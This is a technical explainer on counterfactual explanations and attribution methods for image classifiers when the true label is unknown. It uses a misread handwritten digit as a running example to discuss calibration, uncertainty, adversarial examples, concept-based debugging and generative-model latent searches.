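# Explaining a model's decision when the true label is unknown: counterfactuals for confidence and correctness

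## Predictions, labels and counterfactual explanations

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as loan applications into approvals and refusals, or scans into healthy and diseased. Most classifiers now in use are neural networks, which developers train on examples whose correct answers people have already recorded. The trained classifier is then used on inputs whose correct answers nobody has recorded, so anyone explaining why it gave a particular answer can't start from whether that answer was right.

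A counterfactual explanation shows a slightly changed input for which the model gives a different output, and so reveals something the output depends on. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such explanations for automated decisions about people in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. In their standard example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have granted it if the person had earned £45,000.

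Images are a harder case. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) imagines a postal service that uses a classifier to recognise handwritten digits, each a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels, and pays the sender €5 whenever an item goes to the wrong address. Suppose an envelope has a 4 on it whose top is nearly closed. The classifier gives a probability of 0.52 to 9, 0.45 to 4, and 0.03 to the other eight digits together. These probabilities are made up, but *Probing Network Decisions* (Joung, Lee and Choi, 2025) opens with an illustration of a network mistaking a 4 for a 9.

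The *true label* of this image is 4, whether or not anyone has recorded it. The *predicted class*, the one with the highest probability, is 9. The user picks the *target class*, which is the class an explanation is about. A clerk who wonders why the machine did not output 4 has picked 4 as the target class. It is also the true label, though the clerk may have no way of knowing that.

Some inputs have no true label, so more record-keeping would not supply one. Freiesleben mentions images that no one would encounter in reality and cases on which experts disagree. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) gives two examples of such disagreement: a low-resolution photograph that some people took for a cat and others for a dog or a bird, and a skin lesion that clinicians could plausibly take for either a melanoma or a mole.

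### Confidence and calibration

The model's *confidence* is the probability it gives to its predicted class, 0.52 for the envelope. Nothing in the arithmetic of a network guarantees that this number matches how often the network is right. When it does match, the model is *calibrated*. *CalCErt* (2026) states the condition as

$$P(y=\hat{y}\mid \text{confidence}=t)=t \quad \text{for every } t \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

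where $y$ is the true label and $\hat{y}$ the predicted class. Among predictions made with a confidence of 0.9, to take the example in *h-calibration* (2025), about 90% should be correct. To check this, researchers sort a set of labelled predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. The average gap, weighted by the size of the bins, is the expected calibration error.

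A model's accuracy does not indicate how well calibrated it is. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports an accuracy of 86.2% and a calibration error of 0.094 for one recent network, ConvNeXt. A Vision Transformer with a lower accuracy, 81.8%, had a calibration error of only 0.038. Earlier work had found modern networks overconfident, but the current generation in this comparison tended to have confidence below their accuracy.

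Developers can correct a network's confidence after training. The best-known remedy for overconfidence, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a constant greater than 1 before turning them into probabilities. If the constant is 2 and the leftover 0.03 is spread evenly over the eight other digits, the envelope's 0.52 drops to about 0.38 and its 0.45 to about 0.36, but the answer is still 9. Temperature scaling can therefore change confidence considerably without changing any prediction, which matters when judging an explanation of that confidence.

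Calibrated confidence is useful where labels are missing. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes how to estimate a deployed model's accuracy by averaging its confidence over unlabelled inputs, provided the confidence has first been calibrated on labelled ones. According to the paper, existing estimates of this kind do badly when some classes are much rarer than others, as in much medical imaging, so its method calibrates each class separately. The method still needs labelled inputs from elsewhere, and the new inputs have to resemble them. Calibration also describes groups of predictions rather than single ones. If the postal classifier is calibrated, it misreads roughly half of the digits it classifies with a confidence of 0.52, but this doesn't show whether it misread the digit on this envelope.

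### Two sources of uncertainty

Confidence depends on only one probability, whereas *predictive uncertainty* describes how spread out all the probabilities are. A common measure is their entropy, $H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$, which is zero when one class has all the probability. The entropy for the envelope is about 1.25 bits, out of a maximum of 3.3 for ten digits. If the classifier had given 0.52 to 9 and divided the rest evenly among the other nine digits, its confidence would be the same but the entropy would be about twice as high.

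*Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) separates two components of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, typically where classes overlap. For example, some people's 4s look like other people's 9s, and more training examples will not change that. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from having too little training data to determine the model, and it grows for inputs unlike anything in the training set.

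A single list of probabilities cannot show whether a prediction is uncertain because the image is ambiguous or because the model had too little training data. Suppose we train many networks on the same digits and average their outputs. If every network gives the digit on the envelope a probability of 0.52 for 9 and 0.45 for 4, the image is probably ambiguous. But the average is the same if half the networks give 0.97 to 9 and 0.02 to 4 while the other half give 0.07 and 0.88. Each network then strongly favors one digit, but the two halves favor different ones, which suggests missing data. Bayesian neural networks, the models Antorán and colleagues explain, have a probability distribution over their weights instead of one fixed setting, which makes this kind of disagreement measurable.

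A network processes an image in layers, and a *hidden state* is the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. The last hidden state in Joung and colleagues' digit classifier has 256 numbers. A second, smaller network, called the prober, uses those numbers to estimate whether the classifier is correct.

A *feature attribution* scores each part of the input, such as each pixel, for its influence on the output for one class. People usually view it as a heat map over the image. The envelope has ten such maps, one for each digit, and someone has to decide which to compare.

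### Finding the nearest different answer

The standard counterfactual problem, as Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, write it in their review of the field, is

$$x^{*}=\arg\min_{x'}\; d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x')=t.$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $f$ the classifier, $t$ the target class and $d$ a measure of distance. The counterfactual is the input closest to the original among all those the model puts in the target class. For the clerk's question, it is the image classified as 4 that most resembles the digit on the envelope.

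Nobody can go through all possible images, so Wachter and colleagues turned the condition into a penalty:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,(f(x')-t)^2+d(x,x'),$$

with $f$ and $t$ now standing for numerical outputs. Training a network means adjusting its weights while the data stay as they are. The search for a counterfactual does the reverse. It holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input, with the same optimisation software, and raises the weight $\lambda$ on the penalty until the output is close enough to the target. Because such a search can get stuck, Wachter and colleagues ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result.

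The counterfactual depends heavily on the distance function $d$. One of their test models predicted law students' first-year grades from race, entrance exam score and earlier grade average. For a student with a predicted score of −0.19, an exam score of 30.5 and a grade average of 3.3, they computed what would raise the prediction to 0, the average. Ordinary Euclidean distance gave a grade average of 3.7, an exam score of 30.7, and a value of −0.65 for race, a variable that can only be 0 or 1. When they divided each variable by its standard deviation, the result was an exam score of 33.0 with everything else unchanged. Changing the distance function had shifted the apparent explanation from grades to the exam, for the same student and model.

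A nearest counterfactual has a strong implication, which *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) states for two classes: the model must give the original answer for every input closer to the original than the counterfactual is. One can check this without labels by sampling closer inputs and running the model on them.

The formula does not determine the target class, so it must be chosen separately. With two classes, the target is usually the one the model did not predict. *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) points out that this rule fails when the input has missing values, because the model's original prediction is then unknown. That paper has the user specify the target. Freiesleben writes that the person choosing is usually an applicant who wants the loan or an engineer who wants to know whether the model can tell two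 kinds of object apart. When no person is involved, the choice can be random. In *Counterfactual Training* (2026), Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues generate counterfactuals while a model is still learning and draw each target from the classes the model does not currently predict.

For the envelope, the target can be any of the nine digits other than 9, and each leads to a different edited image. If the true label were on record, it would be the obvious target, because the question would then be what kept the model from the right answer. Without it, the clerk can choose the digit the model ranked second or the one they read themselves. Either choice yields a valid counterfactual, but neither is evidence that the digit is a 4.

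### Adversarial examples

On images, the search for a nearest counterfactual often finds an *adversarial example*, which security researchers already knew about. This is an input that resembles real data and that a model misclassifies, usually because someone has altered it slightly for that purpose. The optimisation problem is the same, and Wachter and colleagues described the smallest such alteration as "a counterfactual by a different name". But they noted that the usual attacks make tiny changes to a great many variables and produce inputs just outside the space of real images, which are of little use as explanations.

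Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, consider counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples formally equivalent. They locate the difference in meaning, since a change in income, unlike a change in one pixel, is something one can tell a person about. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for generating the two are equivalent and derive upper bounds on how far apart their solutions can be.

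Freiesleben makes a good argument that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are not equivalent. A classifier that is always right still has counterfactuals, such as a 9 that looks much like a given 3, but it has no adversarial examples because it misclassifies nothing. Misclassification is therefore part of the definition of an adversarial example but not of a counterfactual. He also notes a smaller difference, that a counterfactual must be the closest input with a different answer, whereas an adversarial example works just as well if it is somewhat further away.

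Under this definition, whether an edited image is adversarial depends on its true label, even when nobody knows that label. Suppose the search adds faint specks to the digit on the envelope and the classifier now outputs 4. The image is adversarial if the writer meant a 9, but not if the writer meant a 4, because the output is then correct, however strange the specks look. Nobody in the sorting office can tell which digit the writer meant, but they can judge whether the edit looks like handwriting.

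### The other meaning of "counterfactual"

Researchers in causal inference use the word "counterfactual" differently, as Antorán and colleagues note. They start from assumptions about which variables cause which, set one variable to a new value, and work out what would have happened to the others. A counterfactual explanation makes no such assumptions. Wachter and colleagues left them out deliberately because accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to a lay audience.

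*Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) shows how a model's prediction differs from the true label. The prediction is always an effect of the input, but the true label may be a cause of it. When someone writes a 4 on an envelope, the digit they mean to write determines the marks they make. Erasing some of the ink can change the classifier's output but not what the writer meant. A causal counterfactual would describe how the envelope would have looked if the writer had meant a 9, which requires a model of how people write.

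Their experiments used digit images in which thicker strokes cause higher brightness. When they raised the brightness while keeping this causal law, the strokes also became thicker. When they set the brightness by intervention, which cut its link to thickness, the strokes didn't change and some of the resulting digits looked unlike any in the data. A counterfactual explanation of the classifier supports conclusions only about the classifier's output, not about handwriting or what the digit really is.

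### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two virtues of explanations that people tend to confuse, although an explanation can have one without the other. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to a person, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output.

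The specks on the envelope are a faithful but implausible explanation. Adding them changes the classifier's output from 9 to 4, though a clerk would dismiss them as dirt. An explanation can also be plausible but unfaithful. Suppose a generative model, which produces realistic images, redraws the digit as a tidy 4 with an open top and also makes the vertical stroke a little thinner. Suppose too that the thinner stroke alone is enough to change the output to 4, while opening the top alone leaves it at 9. A clerk looking at the redrawn digit would wrongly conclude that the nearly closed top caused the classifier to output 9. Making the two edits separately would expose the error.

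*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) compares three methods for altering an image of a 9 so that a classifier labels it a 7. One method minimised the distance from the original image and produced one almost indistinguishable from it. Another relied on the classifier's uncertainty and produced what looked like an adversarial example. The third searched with the help of a generative model and produced a believable 7. The classifier gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7, so its output was not enough to determine which image explained it best. The believable 7 also depended partly on the generative model, and what that model had learned about 7s may differ from what the classifier had learned.

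They formally define a counterfactual as plausible if it could have come from $p(x\mid t)$, the distribution of real inputs in the target class. It is faithful if it could have come from $p_\theta(x\mid t)$, the distribution of inputs in that class as the model has learned it. This definition of faithfulness is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's. An image that barely crosses into class 4 correctly shows what changes the classifier's prediction, but it may still be far from typical of what the classifier has learned about 4s.

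Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness also comes in degrees, because any explanation simplifies the model and will be wrong somewhere. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this view and adds that a check must be able to refute the explanation, with credit given in proportion to the counterfactual predictions that come true. Such a check does not use recorded answers. Jacovi and Goldberg would exclude them even where they exist, because people need explanations of a model's wrong predictions as much as of its right ones, and an evaluator who has the correct answer tends to judge what the model should have done.

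## Which explanation methods need the true label

Joung and colleagues write that traditional explanation methods mostly analyse models "under the assumption of knowing the target label". Whether a given method makes this assumption depends on what it explains.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) fits 26 explanation methods into one scheme. All of them remove parts of the input, such as patches of an image that are greyed out, and measure how some quantity changes. If we count close variants as one, twelve measure the change in the model's prediction. Eight measure the change in the loss, which is how far the prediction is from the true label, either on one input or over a whole dataset. Three compare the prediction with the model's own output on the intact input, which doesn't require the true label. One method, INVASE, averages the loss over the labels the input could have had.

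The same distinction applies to methods that remove nothing, such as counterfactual search:

| What the method explains | True label | Target class | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's loss or error | Needed | No separate choice | Permutation importance (shuffle one feature across a dataset and see how much accuracy drops); influence functions (estimate how the loss would change without a given training example); Shapley values of the loss (divide the loss among the features) |
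| The output for one class | Not needed | Needed | Saliency maps (heat maps of the pixels that affect an output); LIME and SHAP (score parts of the input by removing them); ordinary counterfactuals |
| Uncertainty or a hidden state | Not needed | Not needed | Explanations of entropy; explanations of learned representations |

### The loss on an unlabelled digit

Developers usually train classifiers to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the true label. The classifier gives the digit on the envelope a probability of 0.45 of being a 4 and 0.52 of being a 9, so the loss is 0.80 if the digit is a 4 and 0.65 if it is a 9.

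Those values are not far apart, but an explanation of the loss usually relies on its gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as each of the classifier's raw scores rises. Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, work with this gradient, which for each class is the class's probability, minus 1 if the class is the true label. For the envelope that gives:

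| | Score for 4 | Score for 9 |
|---|---|---|
| If the true label is 4 | −0.55 | +0.52 |
| If the true label is 9 | +0.45 | −0.48 |

Both signs change with the label. Over all ten digits, the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, about 176 degrees apart. Changing the label would therefore reverse most of the signs in a heat map of the pixels that increase the loss. Pixels that push the classifier towards 9 would be causes of an error if the label were 4, but support for the right answer if it were 9. Dropping the signs would give nearly the same map for either label, but that map would only show which pixels matter for choosing between 4 and 9, which an ordinary saliency map for either digit also shows.

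Influence functions have the same difficulty. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, give the standard estimate of how much the loss on an input would change if the model had never seen training example $n$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\left\langle \nabla_\theta L(z),\; H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z^{n})\right\rangle .$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The training example $z^n$ has a label, and the input being examined, $z$, must have one too. If the gradient for the envelope reverses, training images that lowered the envelope's loss now raise it.

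One could guess the label. Ash and colleagues do so for another purpose, choosing which unlabelled examples people should label next. They want examples that would change the model a lot. The size of the change depends on the missing label, so they compute the gradient as if the predicted class were correct. They prove that this guess gives the smallest gradient of any label. For the envelope, the gradient's length is 0.66 if the label is 9, 0.76 if it is 4 and 1.21 if it is any other digit, each multiplied by the length of the last hidden state. A conservative estimate of the length is fine for ranking examples, but the guess is much less useful for explaining an error, because the explanation depends on the gradient's direction and using the predicted class as the label means assuming there was no error.

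Averaging over the possible labels doesn't work either. If we weight each label by the probability the classifier gives it, the average gradient is exactly zero. The average loss is 0.87 nats (1.25 bits), which is the entropy of the prediction. So averaging over the labels explains the model's uncertainty instead of its error.

Permutation importance needs labels, but they can come from an old dataset. It describes which features the model's accuracy depends on in general, but doesn't explain the model's decision about this envelope.

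### Explaining the output for one class

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which doesn't need the true label. LIME divides an image into patches, greys out random selections of them and runs the model on each altered copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the probability of one class from the patches still visible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The patches with the largest coefficients are the explanation. SHAP instead gives each feature its Shapley value, which is the average change in the prediction from adding that feature, taken over every order in which the features could be added.

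Both methods explain one class at a time. Crabbé and van der Schaar write that people typically choose the true label when they know it and the predicted class when they do not. Joung and colleagues are therefore criticising a real habit, but the methods can explain any class.

Explaining the predicted class instead of the true one gives a misleading result when the prediction is wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues show a photograph that includes an acoustic guitar. A network gave it probabilities of 0.32 for electric guitar, 0.24 for acoustic guitar and 0.21 for Labrador, and LIME's explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard. They argue that this "enhances trust in the classifier" despite the mistake, because the network had not behaved unreasonably. That is fair if the reader can see that the guitar is acoustic, but a reader who cannot would see a sensible reason for a wrong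 answer and might well accept the answer. Likewise, a map for 9 on the envelope could highlight the nearly closed top, which is a good reason to read a 9 whether or not the writer meant one.

Showing the maps for every class avoids this but leaves the reader to decide which to believe. Joung and colleagues object that comparing maps takes a lot of work and that the interpreter's bias affects the result. A clerk who already thinks the digit is a 4 will probably look for support in the map for 4. Counterfactuals with different targets have the same problem.

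### What people make of explained mistakes

Researchers have tested such explanations on people using images that a model got wrong, with mixed results. In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with LIME's. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group looked twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change. It also mattered that the students could tell a husky from a wolf and knew that snow does not make an animal a wolf, because this let them recognize the reliance on snow that LIME revealed as a flaw.

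Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, found that heat maps made people worse at understanding mistakes. They showed online workers a misclassified photograph with its correct label and asked them to pick the model's wrong answer from five options. Some workers also saw five heat maps made with three popular methods. In the first experiment, accuracy was 0.81 without the maps and 0.73 with them. A second, better controlled experiment used the same 200 photographs in both conditions and kept the two groups of workers separate. Accuracy was 0.73 without the maps and 0.63 with them.

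The maps reduced accuracy mainly on two kinds of mistake. In the second experiment, they lowered it from 0.84 to 0.66 when the model had confused things that look alike, and from 0.59 to 0.41 when it had relied on the background. A person who knows the right answer can often guess a similar-looking wrong one, and the maps may have distracted people from doing that. The maps also show which parts of the image the model used, but not which class those parts supported. Shen and Huang caution that they showed all the maps together, so a single good one might have worked better.

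Counterfactuals at least have a definite class as their target. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, compared computer-generated counterfactuals with edits made by people. They asked 42 students to edit images from a set of 50 handwritten digits that a classifier had misread, using an on-screen pen and eraser. For each image, the students were told both the classifier's label and the correct one, for example that it had labelled a 5 as a 3, and they changed the image to help the classifier label it correctly. The researchers also ran four counterfactual methods, including the one by Wachter and colleagues, on the same images.

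Three of the four methods made much smaller changes than the students did, even compared with the half of the students who were told to make the smallest change possible. The exception was a method that searches with a generative model. The students' edits looked more like typical members of the correct class, and the classifier's average certainty, over repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off, was 0.94 for their edits and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the four methods. In a pilot with five people and a different set of drawings, participants corrected a helicopter that the model had classified as a mushroom by adding rotor blades, while the methods changed a few scattered pixels or failed.

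Delaney and colleagues conclude that minimal edits are not the explanations people would give. The machine edits are less plausible in the sense defined earlier, but that does not make them less faithful. The students knew nothing about how the classifier worked, so they drew what a 5 should look like. The comparison also used the average of all the participants' edits for each image, and averaging can itself make a drawing more typical. Finally, the students needed the correct label to do their task, while the search does not use it. If they had been given the envelope and told that it shows a 4, they would presumably have opened the top of the digit. If the correct label was 9, they would have had no mistake to correct.

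### Explanations that involve no class

Some quantities do not refer to any particular class. One is entropy, and a later section covers counterfactuals that reduce a model's uncertainty. Another is the hidden state, which Crabbé and van der Schaar explain in models without classes, such as networks trained to remove noise from images.

For a classifier, Crabbé and van der Schaar propose weighting the attribution for each class by its probability and adding up the results, so the user doesn't have to choose a class. The sum is close to the usual attribution map for a class when that class has nearly all the probability, and they expect it to reflect the contribution of each class when the probabilities are balanced.

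The sum would work poorly on the envelope. The digits 9 and 4 share 97% of the probability, so a pixel that raises the probability of one lowers the other's by nearly the same amount. The two attributions have opposite signs and largely cancel, leaving about 0.52 − 0.45 = 0.07 of the original score. Because the two probabilities are so close, the pixels that decide between 4 and 9 get small scores.

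For a hidden state, they replace the probabilities with the numbers in the state itself. If $f(x)$ is the hidden state for the original input and $f(\tilde{x})$ the one for an altered copy, they explain

$$g_x(\tilde{x})=\langle f(x), f(\tilde{x})\rangle ,$$

the inner product of the two. This is a single number, so SHAP and similar methods can explain it as they would the probability of a class. Numbers that are large in the original hidden state count for more, and those at zero don't count.

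To check the resulting scores, Crabbé and van der Schaar masked the highest-scoring pixels or time steps in three models, one each for digits, heartbeat recordings and colour photographs. This moved the hidden state much further than masking random ones, and the test used no labels. They also extended influence functions and related methods to find the training examples most relevant to a hidden state. They used true labels to check this second method, measuring how often the top-ranked examples had the same label as the input.

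These scores describe everything the hidden state contains, including information the classifier may not use when it picks a class. They can show what the network encoded from the image on the envelope, but not why it picked 9 over 4.

### Conceptual counterfactual explanations

When the true label is known, one can explain a mistake directly. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2022) does this with concepts that people can name. If a network misclassifies a zebra as an African hunting dog, the method can show that more "stripes" would have corrected the prediction.

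They first compile a library of 170 concepts, which include objects, settings, textures and image qualities such as blurriness. For each concept, they collect 100 images that show it and 100 that do not, and train a linear classifier to separate the network's hidden states for the two sets. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary is the *concept vector*, and moving a hidden state in that direction amounts to adding the concept. They discard any concept whose classifier is less than 70% accurate on new images, which leaves 168.

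The search works on the hidden state $h$ of the misclassified image and leaves the pixels alone. It looks for a list of scores $w$, one for each concept, that solves

$$\min_{w}\; L\big(y,\; f_{\text{top}}(h+w\tilde{C})\big)+\alpha|w|_1+\beta|w|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad w^{\min}\le w\le w^{\max}.$$

$L$ is the cross-entropy loss, $y$ the true label and $f_{\text{top}}$ the part of the network after the hidden state. $\tilde{C}$ holds the concept vectors, scaled so that a score of 1 adds the largest amount of the concept found in the images used to learn it. The first term pulls the prediction towards the true label, and the two penalties keep the scores small, with most near zero. A large positive score means that adding the concept would help correct the mistake, and a large negative score means that removing it would.

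The limits on $w$ keep the changes realistic. The search cannot add a concept that the image already shows, remove one that it lacks, or go beyond the amounts seen in real images. It uses gradient descent and, after each step, moves any score outside its permitted range back to the nearest limit. In one test, Abid and colleagues trained a model on dogs that always appeared with either water or a bed. For a misclassified dog already standing in water, a simpler version that tried one concept at a time still recommended adding water. With the limits, the score for water fell.

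Checking such explanations requires models whose faults are known. Abid and colleagues trained 20 classifiers to recognise five kinds of animal. Each classifier had one planted *spurious correlation*, a link that holds in the training images but has nothing to do with the class. One classifier's training images showed dogs only in snow, and its accuracy on dogs was 76% with snow and 12% without. For each classifier, they took 50 misclassified images that lacked the planted concept and checked whether the three highest-ranked concepts included it.

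| Method | Planted concept in the top three |
|---|---|
| Full method | 95% |
| One concept at a time | 91% |
| CoCoX, an earlier counterfactual method | 73% |
| Full method on a model with no planted correlation | 4% |
| Random choice | 2% |

This is strong evidence that the explanations describe the models, because the same images gave very different results when the model had no planted fault. The average hides some exceptions, such as the bird images, where "water" was still in the top three for 66% of images with the unbiased model, perhaps because it had learned that link during its earlier training on ImageNet. The full method also did little better than the search that tries one concept at a time, so most of its success seems to come from the concept vectors and the label. When the library lacked the planted concept, the method could only return related ones, such as "sofa" and "headboard"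 for a bed.

Abid and colleagues then applied the method to two medical classifiers. The first sorted photographs of skin into 114 conditions with only 20% accuracy. Its training data for allergic contact dermatitis contained 259 images of the lightest skin tones, 137 of intermediate ones and 24 of dark ones. The method listed "dark skin type" among the three most negative concepts for 23 of 24 misclassified test images of this condition on dark skin. In other images it identified blur, body hair or too little zoom, which a dermatologist considered plausible reasons for the errors. It sometimes also returned concepts such as "ashcan", which the user has to recognise as irrelevant.

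The second classifier was trained to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, using images taken from the front or back at one hospital. Abid and colleagues applied their method to 150 side views from another hospital, all of which the classifier had got wrong. "Lateral view" had the most negative score in all 150. That fits the lack of side views in the training data, but the test included no side views that the classifier got right. Running the method on those would show whether the concept's score separates mistakes from correct answers or only identifies the angle.

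### Where the label is indispensable

Although this method is designed for mistakes, its formula works with any class in place of $y$. The chest X-ray classifier has only two classes, so the target could be the class it did not predict. The search would then give the same scores for those 150 images without using their labels, though the labels were needed to identify the images as mistakes. For the classifier with 114 skin conditions, the labels also determined which of the 113 other conditions to target.

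Joung and colleagues' claim is therefore correct for explanations of mistakes but too broad for explanations in general. Saliency maps, LIME, SHAP and ordinary counterfactuals need a target class, which can be any class, though people often choose the true label. If the clerk with the envelope searches for a counterfactual with 4 as the target, the result will show what would make the classifier output 4, but it explains a mistake only if the writer meant a 4. Joung and colleagues instead explain a prober's estimate that the classifier is right. Training the prober requires labels, but the input being explained doesn't need one, and the user doesn't have to choose among ten digits.

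## Finding an edit that is realistic

Counterfactual searches differ mainly in the score they optimize. An ordinary search raises the probability of a target class, one that explains uncertainty lowers the entropy, and the one by Joung and colleagues raises the prober's estimate that the classifier is right. All three follow much the same procedure and have much the same difficulty, because most small changes to an image's pixels make it less realistic.

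### Changing the pixels directly

The simplest search is gradient ascent on the pixels. If $s(x)$ is the score of image $x$, its gradient $\nabla_x s$ lists how fast the score rises as each pixel gets brighter. The search changes every pixel in proportion to its entry in that list,

$$x \leftarrow x+\eta\,\nabla_x s(x),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size, and repeats this until the score reaches a chosen threshold.

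*Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals With Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2024) explains why the result is usually an adversarial example. Realistic images occupy the data manifold, a thin region in the space of all possible images. A handwritten digit varies in a limited number of ways, such as slant, stroke width and loop size, whereas a 28 by 28 pixel image can vary in 784. Most directions therefore lead off the manifold. The classifier's training images all lay on it, so training did little to determine how the output changes in those directions, and the gradient there is largely arbitrary. Following it adds the kind of faint specks that changed the classifier's answer for the envelope from 9 to 4. Penalising distance from the original doesn't prevent this, because the specks are a very small change.

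### Changing a latent code instead

The usual remedy is to search among the images that a generative model can produce. Such a model, $g$, turns a latent code $z$ into an image $g(z)$. The search first encodes the original image as a code. It then works out how the score of the decoded image changes with each number in the code, and takes a step:

$$z \leftarrow z+\lambda\,\nabla_z\, s(g(z)).$$

After each step, the method decodes the new latent code and runs the classifier on the result. It stops when the score passes the threshold or after a fixed number of steps. According to *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025), any off-the-shelf generator works if it has a low-dimensional latent space that can encode images accurately.

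A short calculation shows what the detour through the code changes. Let $J$ be the generator's Jacobian, a table with a row for every pixel and a column for every number in the code, whose entries give how fast each pixel changes as each number increases. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the code is $J^{\top}\nabla_x s$. A small change $\Delta z$ in the code changes the image by about $J\Delta z$. Putting the two together,

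$$g\big(z+\lambda J^{\top}\nabla_x s\big)\;\approx\; g(z)+\lambda\, JJ^{\top}\nabla_x s .$$

A step on the pixels would have moved the image by $\eta\nabla_x s$, so apart from the step size, the two steps differ only by the matrix $JJ^{\top}$. If a pattern of pixel changes is at right angles to every change the generator can make to the current image, $J^{\top}$ maps it to zero, which removes it from the step. With a code of 20 numbers, at most 20 of the 784 independent directions remain.

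Suppose a digit can change in only two ways. Moving along the first axis opens its top, and moving along the second adds specks. The gradient of the score is $(1, 10)$, so the classifier is ten times as sensitive to specks as to the top. The generator can open and close the top but cannot produce specks, which makes $J$ the column $(1,0)$:

$$JJ^{\top}\begin{pmatrix}1\\10\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\10\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

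With a step size of 0.1, the pixel search moves by $(0.1, 1)$ and the latent search by $(0.1, 0)$. The pixel step raises the score by about 10.1 and the latent step by 0.1. If the gradient stayed the same, the latent search would need an edit ten times as long for the same rise. If the gradient were $(0,10)$, the latent search would not move and would end without a counterfactual, even though a few specks would change the answer.

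Many generators can make every kind of change to some degree. The matrix $JJ^{\top}$ weights each direction by the square of how readily the generator moves in it. If this generator could add specks a tenth as readily as it opens the top, $JJ^{\top}$ would multiply the second entry by 0.01, and the step would point along $(1, 0.1)$.

Dombrowski and colleagues prove that for a well-trained generator these weights favour realistic changes. They model the data as a thin layer around the manifold and show that the entries of $JJ^{\top}$ for directions leading out of the layer go to zero as its thickness does. The generator has to fit nearly all its probability into the layer, so it squeezes the latent space in those directions, and a step in the latent code hardly moves the image out of the layer. The proof shows that edits stay near realistic images, but not that the classifier relies on the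 changes that remain.

### Autoencoders and flows

The derivation assumes that decoding the code of an image gives back the image. How nearly this holds depends on the generator.

A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short code with one network and rebuilds it with another. Training makes the rebuilt image resemble the original, but some detail is lost. Dombrowski and colleagues' rebuilt digits were slightly fuzzy. The search therefore starts from a reconstruction of the envelope. Since the classifier's probabilities for 9 and 4 are so close, the blur alone might change the predicted digit before the search begins. To see what the search changed, one has to compare the edited image with the reconstruction, not the original.

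A *normalizing flow* avoids this problem. All its steps are invertible, so each image has exactly one code, and decoding that code returns the original. The code must therefore have as many numbers as the image has pixels, which takes a lot of memory for large images. $J$ is then a square, invertible matrix, so no direction is lost completely. Even an image covered in specks has a code, so a flow can still produce such images, although it makes them hard to reach. An autoencoder with a short code excludes most of them, along with some real detail. CLUE, the uncertainty method by Antorán and colleagues, uses a variational autoencoder, and they varied its capacity to see how it affects the explanations. Joung and colleagues use a flow with their prober.

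Dombrowski and colleagues call the edits they find with a flow *diffeomorphic counterfactuals*, because a diffeomorphism is a smooth map with a smooth inverse. They first tested the method on data from a manifold they knew exactly, a helix in three-dimensional space, with the upper half as one class and the lower half as the other. Across 1,000 successful searches of each kind, the median distance from the helix was 2.34 when they changed the coordinates directly and 0.01 when they changed the code.

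They also searched for edits to handwritten 4s that would make a digit classifier label them 9 with a probability above 0.99. The edits closed the gap at the top of the 4 into a loop and left the stroke width and slant alone. In photographs of faces, the flow-based search for "blond" changed mostly the hair, while the pixel search for the same class added unstructured noise. A network that counts pedestrians gave a similar result. Direct pixel changes made it detect people where there were none, but a second, separately trained network did not detect them. Flow-based edits added visible pedestrians, which both networks counted.

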